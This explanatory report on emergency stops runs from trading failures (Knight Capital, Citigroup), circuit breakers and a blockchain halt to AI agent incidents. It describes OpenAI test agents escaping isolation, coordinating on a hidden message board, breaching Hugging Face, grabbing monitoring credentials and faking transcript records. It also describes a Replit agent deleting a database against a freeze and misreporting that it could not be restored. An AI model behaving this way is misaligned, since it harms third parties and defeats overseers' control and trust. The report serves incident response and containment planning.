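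The faulty system was a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which a counter stopped once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself.

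In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new type of order correctly, but on the eighth the same setting started Power Peg.

That fault turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back.

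#### The delay that did the damage

Knight could have caught the fault before losing any money. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

Once the market opened, senior staff quickly saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. Most of the damage therefore came from the delay in deciding what to do. The technology team searched for the cause while the router was still connected to the market, and the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

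The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $51 million. The true saving is uncertain because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Suspecting the newest code was reasonable, but going back to an earlier version helps only if that version is sound. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause.

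#### The missing controls

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any system that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. No person could have reacted in time, so only a limit that was checked before each order went out could have kept the account near $2 million.

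Staff instead relied on a monitoring screen that displayed positions after the trades had happened. It didn't show the limits or send automatic alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. The router also didn't compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, a check that could have exposed the fault almost immediately.

Knight already had the technology for an automatic stop, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down when they hit their loss limits. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could fail in a similar way.

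### Limits on orders before they reach the market

US law already required better controls. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a market. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The thresholds apply to each customer and to the broker as a whole. The controls must also catch orders that have an abnormal price or size or look like duplicates.

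The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer can't raise its own.

The rule didn't protect Knight, whose staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

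#### The European rules

The EU has more detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends to an exchange. The firm must count orders towards these limits as soon as it sends them, without waiting for a trade. It also needs a throttle that disables its trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times, and only a designated employee may switch the system back on. A throttle on Knight's router might have stopped Power Peg early, depending on where Knight set the limit.

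Automatic alerts must reach staff within five seconds of an event. Each year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Such a test might have revealed the delays in Knight's monitoring screen.

In case these limits fail, the firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. To cancel selectively, it has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use several switches and procedures instead of one button connected to every system, provided that a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset.

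The rules also cover AI trading systems. A non-binding briefing for national regulators (ESMA, 2026) includes guidance on AI in algorithmic trading. The full text, posted by the Dutch regulator AFM, treats hard blocks as mandatory. These are limits that traders can't override, either directly or by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

#### A partial success at Citigroup

A mistake at Citigroup's London business shows how much hard blocks can prevent. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created a $444 billion order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes what happened next:

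- A pop-up displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden.
- Hard blocks and other controls stopped $255 billion of the order.
- The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that divided it into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day.
- Other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the algorithm was running.
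- The trader cancelled everything that was left 14 minutes after entering the order. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

Citigroup lost $48 million because of a typing error, although the algorithm sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken order. The algorithm sold slowly, which helped limit the loss because most of the order was still unsold when the trader noticed the error. Monitoring staff did little to limit the loss, since one team sent its first email about the incident about 20 minutes after the cancellation.

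A hard block on the total value of a basket of shares could have prevented the loss. The FCA (2024) found that the London desk had no such block, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. The London desk did have a limit of $2 billion for each share in the basket, but this was too high to be effective.

### Refusing, cancelling and closing

A trading firm can stop a failing program by refusing its new orders, cancelling its open orders, and closing its positions. Refusing new orders prevents the program from adding to the problem, but orders already waiting at an exchange can still trade. Cancelling removes those orders, except for any that trade before the cancellation arrives. The firm still owns everything the program has bought and owes everything it has sold short. To end that exposure, the firm has to sell what it owns and buy back what it owes.

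When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If the stocks it owned had fallen a further 1% and the stocks it had shorted had risen a further 1%, it would have lost about $66 million more without sending another faulty order. The EU's kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so the European Commission also requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining positions after a shutdown.

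Automatically closing all of a firm's positions would be risky. Selling billions of dollars of shares at once pushes their price down, and a program that miscalculates the firm's positions could sell shares the firm doesn't have. Closing positions also requires new orders, which a block on all trading would stop.

The purchasing agent's company could have a similar problem. It may still have a warehouse full of the wrong parts after staff have stopped the orders. Returning or reselling the parts takes longer, and the company may have to accept a lower price if it's in a hurry.

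### Market-wide halts in the United States and China

Knight and Citigroup each needed to stop only one firm's orders, but a market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone, including traders whose systems are working properly. The US stock market adopted these breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*, published by the US stock exchange IEX, reports that they were triggered only once before 2020, in October 1997.

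China introduced its own version in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week.

| | United States, March 2020 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 7% fall in the S&P 500 index | 5% move in the CSI 300 index |
| Length of first halt | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Next threshold | 13%, another 15-minute halt | 7%, market closed for the day |
| Dates triggered | 9, 12, 16 and 18 March | 4 and 7 January |
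| Outcome | Regulators kept the breaker | Regulators suspended it from 8 January |

On both days in China, the market reached the second threshold within minutes of reopening. On 7 January it closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

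The American halts went better. The New York Stock Exchange, quoted by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, found that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% mark for most of the rest of the day. On the fourth, 16 March, it later fell almost twice as far. The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges and other market participants, reviewed the halts and concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped to design and run the system, so its conclusion isn't independent.

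The gap between thresholds probably explains part of the difference. After the first halt, Chinese investors knew that a further fall of about two percentage points would stop them trading until the next day. American investors were six points from the next halt, which would only be another short pause. But the markets also differed in other ways, since individual investors dominated trading in China and its breaker was new. Shanghai shares also fell by more than 5% on 11 January, after China had removed the breaker, so the breaker can't explain all the selling.

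### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the tendency of traders to hurry to sell before an expected halt, which makes the halt more likely. If trading could stop when the market is down 5%, an investor who might need cash that afternoon has a good reason to sell when it is down 4%. If many investors do the same, their selling pushes the market to the threshold.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this behaviour mathematically. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers compared the same simulated market with and without a breaker, so that any difference came from the breaker. In the model, as prices approach the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading increases and a halt becomes more likely. The researchers report that market data support these predictions.

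*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) finds a related effect in shares that rose to their maximum permitted price during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of that maximum was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of its circuit breaker. This suggests that the prospect of a market-wide halt can make even buyers rush. But the sample was small, and shares that rise during a crash are unusual.

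A World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) study of trading around the four American halts found evidence to the contrary. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, and on average selling pressure eased and returns stabilised afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in defending their halts, but its researchers measured traders' behaviour as well as how fast prices fell.

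Prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold for a halt, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. This is difficult to interpret, because a market is more likely to reach the threshold on a day when prices are falling fast, even if nobody is thinking about the halt. A calmer market after a halt is also weak evidence that the halt calmed it, since halts begin when volatility is unusually high and it would often have eased anyway. The same problem affects *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), an ESMA working paper on 10,000 halts on European exchanges in 2016. According to a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, the paper found lower volatility after halts but a wider gap between buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive.

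The magnet effect is therefore plausible and may be strong in some markets, but a breaker doesn't inevitably cause it, and the breaker's design seems to matter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which a halt triggered by volatility causes less of a rush than one triggered by a particular price.

The circuit breakers proposed for markets of AI agents could have the same problem if agents can predict a halt. An agent told to finish its purchases by the end of the day might place all its orders at once when a shared limit is nearly used up. Nobody has shown that agents do this in practice. Reserving some capacity for essential orders would give agents less reason to rush. Hiding the threshold would make a rush harder to time, but it would also prevent honest users from planning.

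### The BNB Chain halt, October 2022

Blockchains usually have no operator who can stop trading. BNB Chain, a network associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, was a partial exception. On 6 October 2022, an attacker exploited a flaw in the network's bridge, the software that moves coins between two of its blockchains, and obtained 2 million newly created BNB coins worth roughly $570 million.

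The attacker then began swapping and borrowing against the coins to move value to other blockchains. The network's first estimate was that $70–80 million had left, and later estimates were around $100 million or slightly more. Over 80% of the value stayed behind, mainly because the network stopped before the attacker could move it.

No single person or company could stop the chain. The network's core team had to contact its 26 active validators, the operators whose computers approve transactions, one by one across different time zones and ask them to suspend work. This lengthened the delay. It was still feasible with 26 known operators, but probably wouldn't have been with thousands of independent ones.

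The halt lasted several hours and blocked every user's transactions. Before restarting the network, the validators installed an update that disabled the bridge and blocked the attacker's addresses, without which the attacker could have continued. The halt couldn't recover money already moved to other blockchains, where BNB Chain's validators had no authority. An automatic limit on how much the bridge could release in an hour might have kept the loss much smaller and left the rest of the network running.

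### How far the comparison goes

Knight's orders had to pass through a few connections to exchanges, and closing those would have stopped every faulty trade. All trading on an exchange passes through that exchange, and its rules bind every member. An AI agent, by contrast, may act through email, a supplier's website, a cloud account and a script on someone else's computer, with a different company in charge of each.

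Standard orders also make automatic checks much easier. Every order to buy shares has a price, a quantity and an identifier, so software can add up the exposure and cancel the right orders. An agent's email promising a customer a refund creates an obligation, but software may not recognise it as one, and no standard message cancels it.

The comparison can also make the purchasing agent seem harder to stop than it is. Knight's router made almost 1,500 trades a second, while the agent places two orders a minute. A person who is watching the agent and has permission to act has a realistic chance of stopping it. Thousands of such agents would be much closer to Knight's situation.

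Prices are the hardest feature of markets to reproduce for AI agents. A share has a known price at almost every moment of the trading day, so a firm can set a loss limit in dollars and track its losses against it. A leak of patients' records has no such price, so an operator can instead limit how many records an agent may open in an hour, though a single record could do more harm than a thousand others.

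## What happened in real incidents: case reports, drills and surveys

Investigators could reconstruct Knight's failure almost minute by minute because exchanges record every order. We now have a record of one AI agent failure that is nearly as detailed. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

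Three accounts cover the attack. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, with a timeline of its own response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. They investigated for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and described what the agents did and why.

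In the test, ExploitGym, agents must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, and agents given one of these often looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged ideas on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

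The table splits the incident into episodes. Two rows describe the same attack, one from each company's side. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Episode | Onset | Detection | First measure | Onset to detection | Detection to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June | 5 July: OpenAI takes the server offline | About a day at most | 8 days |
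| Attack on Hugging Face, from Hugging Face's side | 11 July, 04:38 | Probably 13 July | 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off access | About 2 days | Probably hours |
| Attack on Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | 11 July, 04:38 | 20 July | 19 July: OpenAI starts stopping the test for another reason | 9 days | None |
| OpenAI's research systems | By 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37: OpenAI starts stopping the test | Not published | 5 hours 34 minutes |

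### A stop that didn't last

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but could install software from a shared package server. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to this server. A security monitor raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Suspicious network activity is normal in such a test, which may have made the alert easy to explain away.

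Agents misused the server for another week, until their heavy traffic brought it down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff found signs that someone had taken it over. They shut the server down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A replacement was running by 01:16 on 6 July, and staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at six minutes past midnight.

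The old credentials had stopped working and the old message board was gone, but new agents found another way out and built another board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the first board. Replacing the server also deleted the messages without changing the model. OpenAI had trained that model during a period when agents were already using an improvised message board, so it still had the tendency to use one.

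The quick restart probably mattered more than the decision on 27 June. Stopping the run that day would have prevented a week of misuse. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face started after 7 July and used a different route, so an earlier stop would have helped against that attack only if OpenAI had used the time to work out what its agents were doing. O'Brien and colleagues' advice to set a higher bar for restarting than for stopping fits this case well.

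The length of the delay also depends on whose knowledge it is measured from. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Measured from that date, OpenAI took 55 days to find the connection to Hugging Face, rather than nine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI itself says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

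### Hugging Face cuts off the agents

The attack began at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when agents obtained internal settings from one of Hugging Face's production machines. At 16:07 they ran their first command on a production machine. They went from a single machine to administrator access in several clusters (groups of machines that run together) in less than 13 hours.

The loss sum works poorly for an attack like this because the rate of harm isn't constant. In the first hours after the agents ran that command, Hugging Face could have isolated a handful of machines. By Sunday morning, it had to treat whole clusters and every credential stored in them as compromised.

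Hugging Face detected the attack with software that looks for unusual activity and uses a language model to separate real signals from noise. It didn't give the exact time in its disclosure, but wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

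On 13 July, Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems. The agents were also using a customer's machine at Modal, a cloud provider, as a base for the attack, so Hugging Face contacted Modal to have them locked out there too. It then closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to the SANS Institute's security course page, *SEC536*. The company's later timeline, excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the last action it could recover at 14:14 on 13 July.

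#### What the agents had already taken

Before losing access, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. Revoking the stolen credentials made them useless, but it couldn't undo the copying of source code or private data.

Early summaries understated the loss. SANS Institute reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents took no user data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, according to which the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the hacking tests. A company that has just cut off an attacker can rarely know what the attacker read, so its first statement about losses deserves caution.

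#### Which stop ended the attack

Most of the agents were already gone before Hugging Face's cut-off, so the cut-off doesn't fully explain why the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators think an outside process killed these agents, but they don't know what it was and didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm it.

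The unexplained stop reduced the attack but did not end it. Nearly a day later, the remaining agents downloaded some of Hugging Face's source code. The cut-off therefore still prevented further harm, but nobody can say how much it would have prevented if all the agents had kept running.

The remaining agents reacted to losing access in different ways. One found that a token had expired, considered making a new one, and then decided to wait. Another thought the error message meant the service was overloaded, and also waited. A third posted on the message board that a Hugging Face credential was no longer valid. These three examples don't show how agents usually react. However, an agent that is waiting for a service to recover may resume what it was doing as soon as the service is back, so an operator should shut down such agents before restoring access for anyone else.

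#### An investigation that safeguards blocked

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried leading commercial AI models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Wijk and colleagues also ran into safeguards when they used an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts, and OpenAI had to switch the safeguards off. A victim without a direct contact at the provider can't count on that. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. Running their own model also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence inside the company.

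### Nine days to make the connection

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

The connection emerged from a separate investigation. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about activity in its own research systems. Staff found that the agents responsible had stored files containing Hugging Face credentials in an outside account. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

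The companies might have found the match three days earlier if they had compared technical details on 17 July. The comparison would have required OpenAI to suspect its own agents, or Hugging Face to share evidence with a customer it had no reason to suspect.

The nine-day delay didn't prolong the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week before, but it left the company preparing for an unknown and possibly hostile attacker. Hugging Face reported the case to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified itself publicly on 21 July, and two days later members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

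The delay was also dangerous for OpenAI, because its tests were still running. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed that material. Shen and colleagues found the same weakness in laboratory tests, where a second agent repeated a dangerous action after reading the first agent's notes.

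### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. OpenAI's timeline shows what the agents did in between:

- At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
- At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying machine.
- At 16:48 they created a new administrator account.
- At 17:34, three minutes before the stop, they completed one of the test's tasks.

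The agents obtained the monitoring tool's credentials less than three hours after the alert. With more time, they might have been able to interfere with the system that had detected them. OpenAI reports no sign that they did, but an operator can't assume that an alert system will still work a few hours after it first detects a problem.

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the deadline to pause would have been 12:33 on 19 July, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

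The rule rightly makes pausing the default when responders are in doubt. It would have changed the decision on 27 June, when responders had a plausible explanation for the activity but no proof that it was harmless. However, responders also need a fast way to carry out a pause. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt all runs of a given test or agent across the company. It was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

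OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI knew what to look for when it ran this check, and it doesn't give the number of false alarms. A page would also have made little difference if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

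### Shutting down the model

OpenAI's later measures grew broader as the company learned more:

1. In the first hours of 20 July, staff ended six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.
2. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and at first denied all outgoing network access to the containers in which its research agents ran. It also cut them off from the package server.
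3. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models that drove the attack. They also locked away the models' weights.
4. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of other models derived from it.
5. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic.

The network cut on 20 July was a blunt measure but a sensible one, because OpenAI didn't yet know every route its agents had found. Blocking only the known routes could have repeated the mistake of early July. Unlike a hospital or bank, a research environment could probably tolerate the interruption.

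The version discovered on 29 July was still running six days after staff had reported the models shut down. Inventories can be incomplete, so a fleet isn't fully stopped until someone has searched for agents missing from the list.

The July restart took two days, but OpenAI set no fixed end date for the later pause. OpenAI is bringing models back one workload at a time, with limits on their network access and closer monitoring and review. Its August report gives no date for resuming work on the main research model. For that model, the pause looks more like a withdrawal, since OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the model.

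### How much of this outsiders could check

The information about the delays at OpenAI comes from the company's own timeline. OpenAI had good reason to investigate thoroughly, but also an interest in how the public judged its response. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, which gives them some support.

Wijk and colleagues checked the agents' behaviour but not the emergency response, which was outside their agreed scope. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, covering activity up to 13 July. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

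The agents' own records weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record, appearing to run one command while running another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. After a failure, an investigator should still compare an agent's record with those of the services it used.

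Outsiders would need more access to test whether an earlier stop would have worked. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder. That would be the closest they could get to rerunning an incident without the emergency measure. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI didn't give them access to the main model.

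### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic has also reported that agents reached real systems during hacking tests. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* attributes this to a configuration error that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. The company published its account in July and expanded it in September.

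An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in the article that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented these incidents. He says the same of an episode in May, when more than 2,000 malicious packages flooded RubyGems, a public software library. Researchers attributed the packages to a swarm of OpenAI agents. He is right about prevention, because nobody shuts down a system before something seems wrong, but a shutdown might still have helped afterwards. On 19 July, for example, stopping the test two hours sooner could have prevented the agents from creating an administrator account in OpenAI's research systems.

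He recommends instead that companies be able to revoke one agent's access without disrupting other work, and that they keep an up-to-date map of the systems each agent can reach. He says these two capabilities consistently distinguish companies that contain an incident from those that don't, but he gives no data. OpenAI's response on 20 July supports having a map, because staff who didn't know all the routes had to cut the whole network. It also shows why a company needs a broad stop for when its map is wrong.

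### A deleted database

Most companies are more likely to lose data to a coding agent than to have their agents attack a stranger. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which sells software for building apps, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin described the incident in public posts at the time.

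Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes before the deletion, but this was only an instruction to the model and didn't remove its permission to change the database. By the time he discovered the loss, stopping the agent couldn't save the data. The agent told him the database couldn't be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked.

A stored copy, rather than the attempt to stop the agent, therefore limited the loss. By contrast, when Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's drive partition, attempts to recover the data largely failed. In an emergency, someone other than the agent should try to restore the backup, even if the agent says there isn't one.

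A backup restores only the data that existed when it was made. Suppose a shop takes 40 orders an hour and makes a backup at 2 a.m. If an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the restored copy will be missing 15 hours of orders, or 600 in total. Staff may be able to rebuild these from payment records and emails. Hourly backups would reduce the loss to at most 40 orders, provided the agent couldn't delete the backups too.

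### Runaway spending

In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for isolating agents, says that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop that uses up tokens than carrying out a grand cyberattack. AI providers charge for tokens, which are small units of text. He is probably right, since a loop needs only an ordinary programming error. But the article gives no number of cases, cost or stopping time, and his remark doesn't show whether spending limits stop such loops.

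In the METR investigation, Wijk and colleagues deliberately used about $400,000 worth of AI services in six days, or roughly $67,000 a day, mostly to have agents read other agents' transcripts. A fleet of agents that ran at that average rate by mistake from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, would cost around $167,000.

OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few companies have such a high limit, and a low limit slows a runaway fleet of agents even when nobody is watching. An operator who raises a limit for one large job should therefore lower it afterwards.

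Phipps recommends isolating and restarting the faulty agent instead of shutting down the whole system. This can work well for a loop that started by chance. It's riskier when the cause is in the model, the task or a shared record, because the restarted agent may make the same mistake. In July, OpenAI's new agents repeated the earlier agents' mistake even though they started with a clean server.

### Cases nobody publishes

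Companies seldom announce a failure that they stopped early. If a purchasing agent places three wrong orders and a supervisor removes its ordering tool, the company cancels the orders and carries on. Keeping quiet is much harder when a company's agents break into another business.

Published cases therefore probably make containment look slower and less successful than it usually is. They can also make it look better, because a company may conceal a serious failure that no outsider has noticed. Since nobody knows how many successes and failures go unpublished, the average delay in the table isn't a reliable estimate of the typical delay.

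The published cases are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how common they are. One well-documented case is enough to show that a restart can bring back a failure, or that staff can see an alert and decide to do nothing. To estimate how often these things happen, companies would also have to record the incidents they contained, including the time of each alert and each emergency measure.

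### Stand-down drills

A company can use a stand-down drill to find out whether it can stop its agents before a real failure happens. It orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost access to the company's systems and is no longer doing anything. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that organisations run this drill before giving agents any access to their systems, and that they include teams of agents in it.

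The drill has to test both conditions, because a session can stay open after its password is revoked, and a script can keep running after the agent that started it has stopped.

Teams of agents make the test harder because another agent can take over the work. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer about ten hours later. The newcomer had the same task and a much larger budget, and it went on to coordinate the work of hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent at that point would have accomplished very little. Agents also posted stolen credentials on the board, so others could use them even after the agent that found them had stopped.

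Some agents set up automatic triggers to send information to the board after they had finished. When an agent submitted its work, its trigger would collect details about the test's scoring and send them to the other agents. A drill that only checked whether the agents were running would have missed these triggers.

A company with ten purchasing agents could run the drill like this:

1. Set up test accounts with pretend suppliers and give the agents a shared job that includes subagents, scheduled orders and a queue.
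2. Order a stop without warning the staff on duty, and record the time.
3. Try every credential the agents held, and check that each service refuses it.
4. Watch the pretend suppliers for new orders for at least a day, so that nightly scripts have a chance to run.
5. Search for processes, notes and messages that the agents left behind.
6. Start a new agent on the same job and see whether it picks up the old work.

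The suppliers' records are better evidence than the agents' reports, which may be wrong or faked. The last step would have been particularly useful at OpenAI, where the new agents repeated the same behaviour even without the old messages.

Timing each stage separately shows where to improve. Suppose staff take 25 minutes to decide, 2 minutes to revoke the credentials and 40 minutes to find a forgotten script. Faster revocation would save almost nothing, but a clear rule on who decides and an accurate list of scripts could save most of an hour. The list also needs to include vendors, because a company may not know whether the vendor or its own head of IT can order the shutdown of an agent built into the vendor's software, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out.

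A successful drill is good evidence that the stop works under the conditions of the drill. It's weaker evidence that the stop will work in a crisis, when the agents may have new tools and the staff may be dealing with angry customers. A company should therefore repeat the drill after each major change of model, tools or permissions. No test can provide certainty, so Homeland Security News Wire's demand that a company be sure of an agent before giving it any access is too strict if it means certainty. But if a company has never tried to stop an agent that can pay suppliers or delete records, it has no good basis for trusting that the stop will work.

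### Surveys of readiness

Surveys suggest that many companies are more confident than they should be. In a WanAware survey reported by IT Brew, about 90% of IT leaders said they could "root out" rogue agents, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much impact such an agent had had. If the same people answered both questions, at least 64% were confident of finding a rogue agent but didn't expect to know its impact that quickly.

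These answers are consistent, because finding an agent is a different task from measuring its effects. OpenAI's responders traced the alert on 27 June to the right test, so they could have truthfully said they were able to find rogue agents. But they misjudged the danger, and OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents had attacked another company.

The figures are weak estimates of readiness. WanAware sells software for monitoring IT systems, so it benefits if companies worry about what they can't see. IT Brew doesn't report how many respondents there were, how WanAware chose them or exactly how the questions were worded. "Root out" could mean finding an agent, stopping it or removing every trace of it. Respondents who have never had to do any of these can only guess.

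Two other figures in the same article are even less informative about emergencies. The software company JumpCloud says that 43% of IT leaders see security concerns as the main barrier to using more agents. This figure, which appears in promotional text, measures worry, and a worried company might prepare well or just put off using agents. CrowdStrike reports that the risky behaviour it detects from agents is growing 2.5 times as fast as that from people. Part of that growth may come from companies using more agents and monitoring them more closely, and the figure doesn't measure how quickly anyone stopped the behaviour.

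A better survey would ask about events instead of confidence. It could ask when a company last ordered its agents to stop without warning the staff, how many minutes passed before the agents' last action, and whether anyone checked with the outside services. Companies that had never run such a test would have to say so, and the rest could report a measured time.
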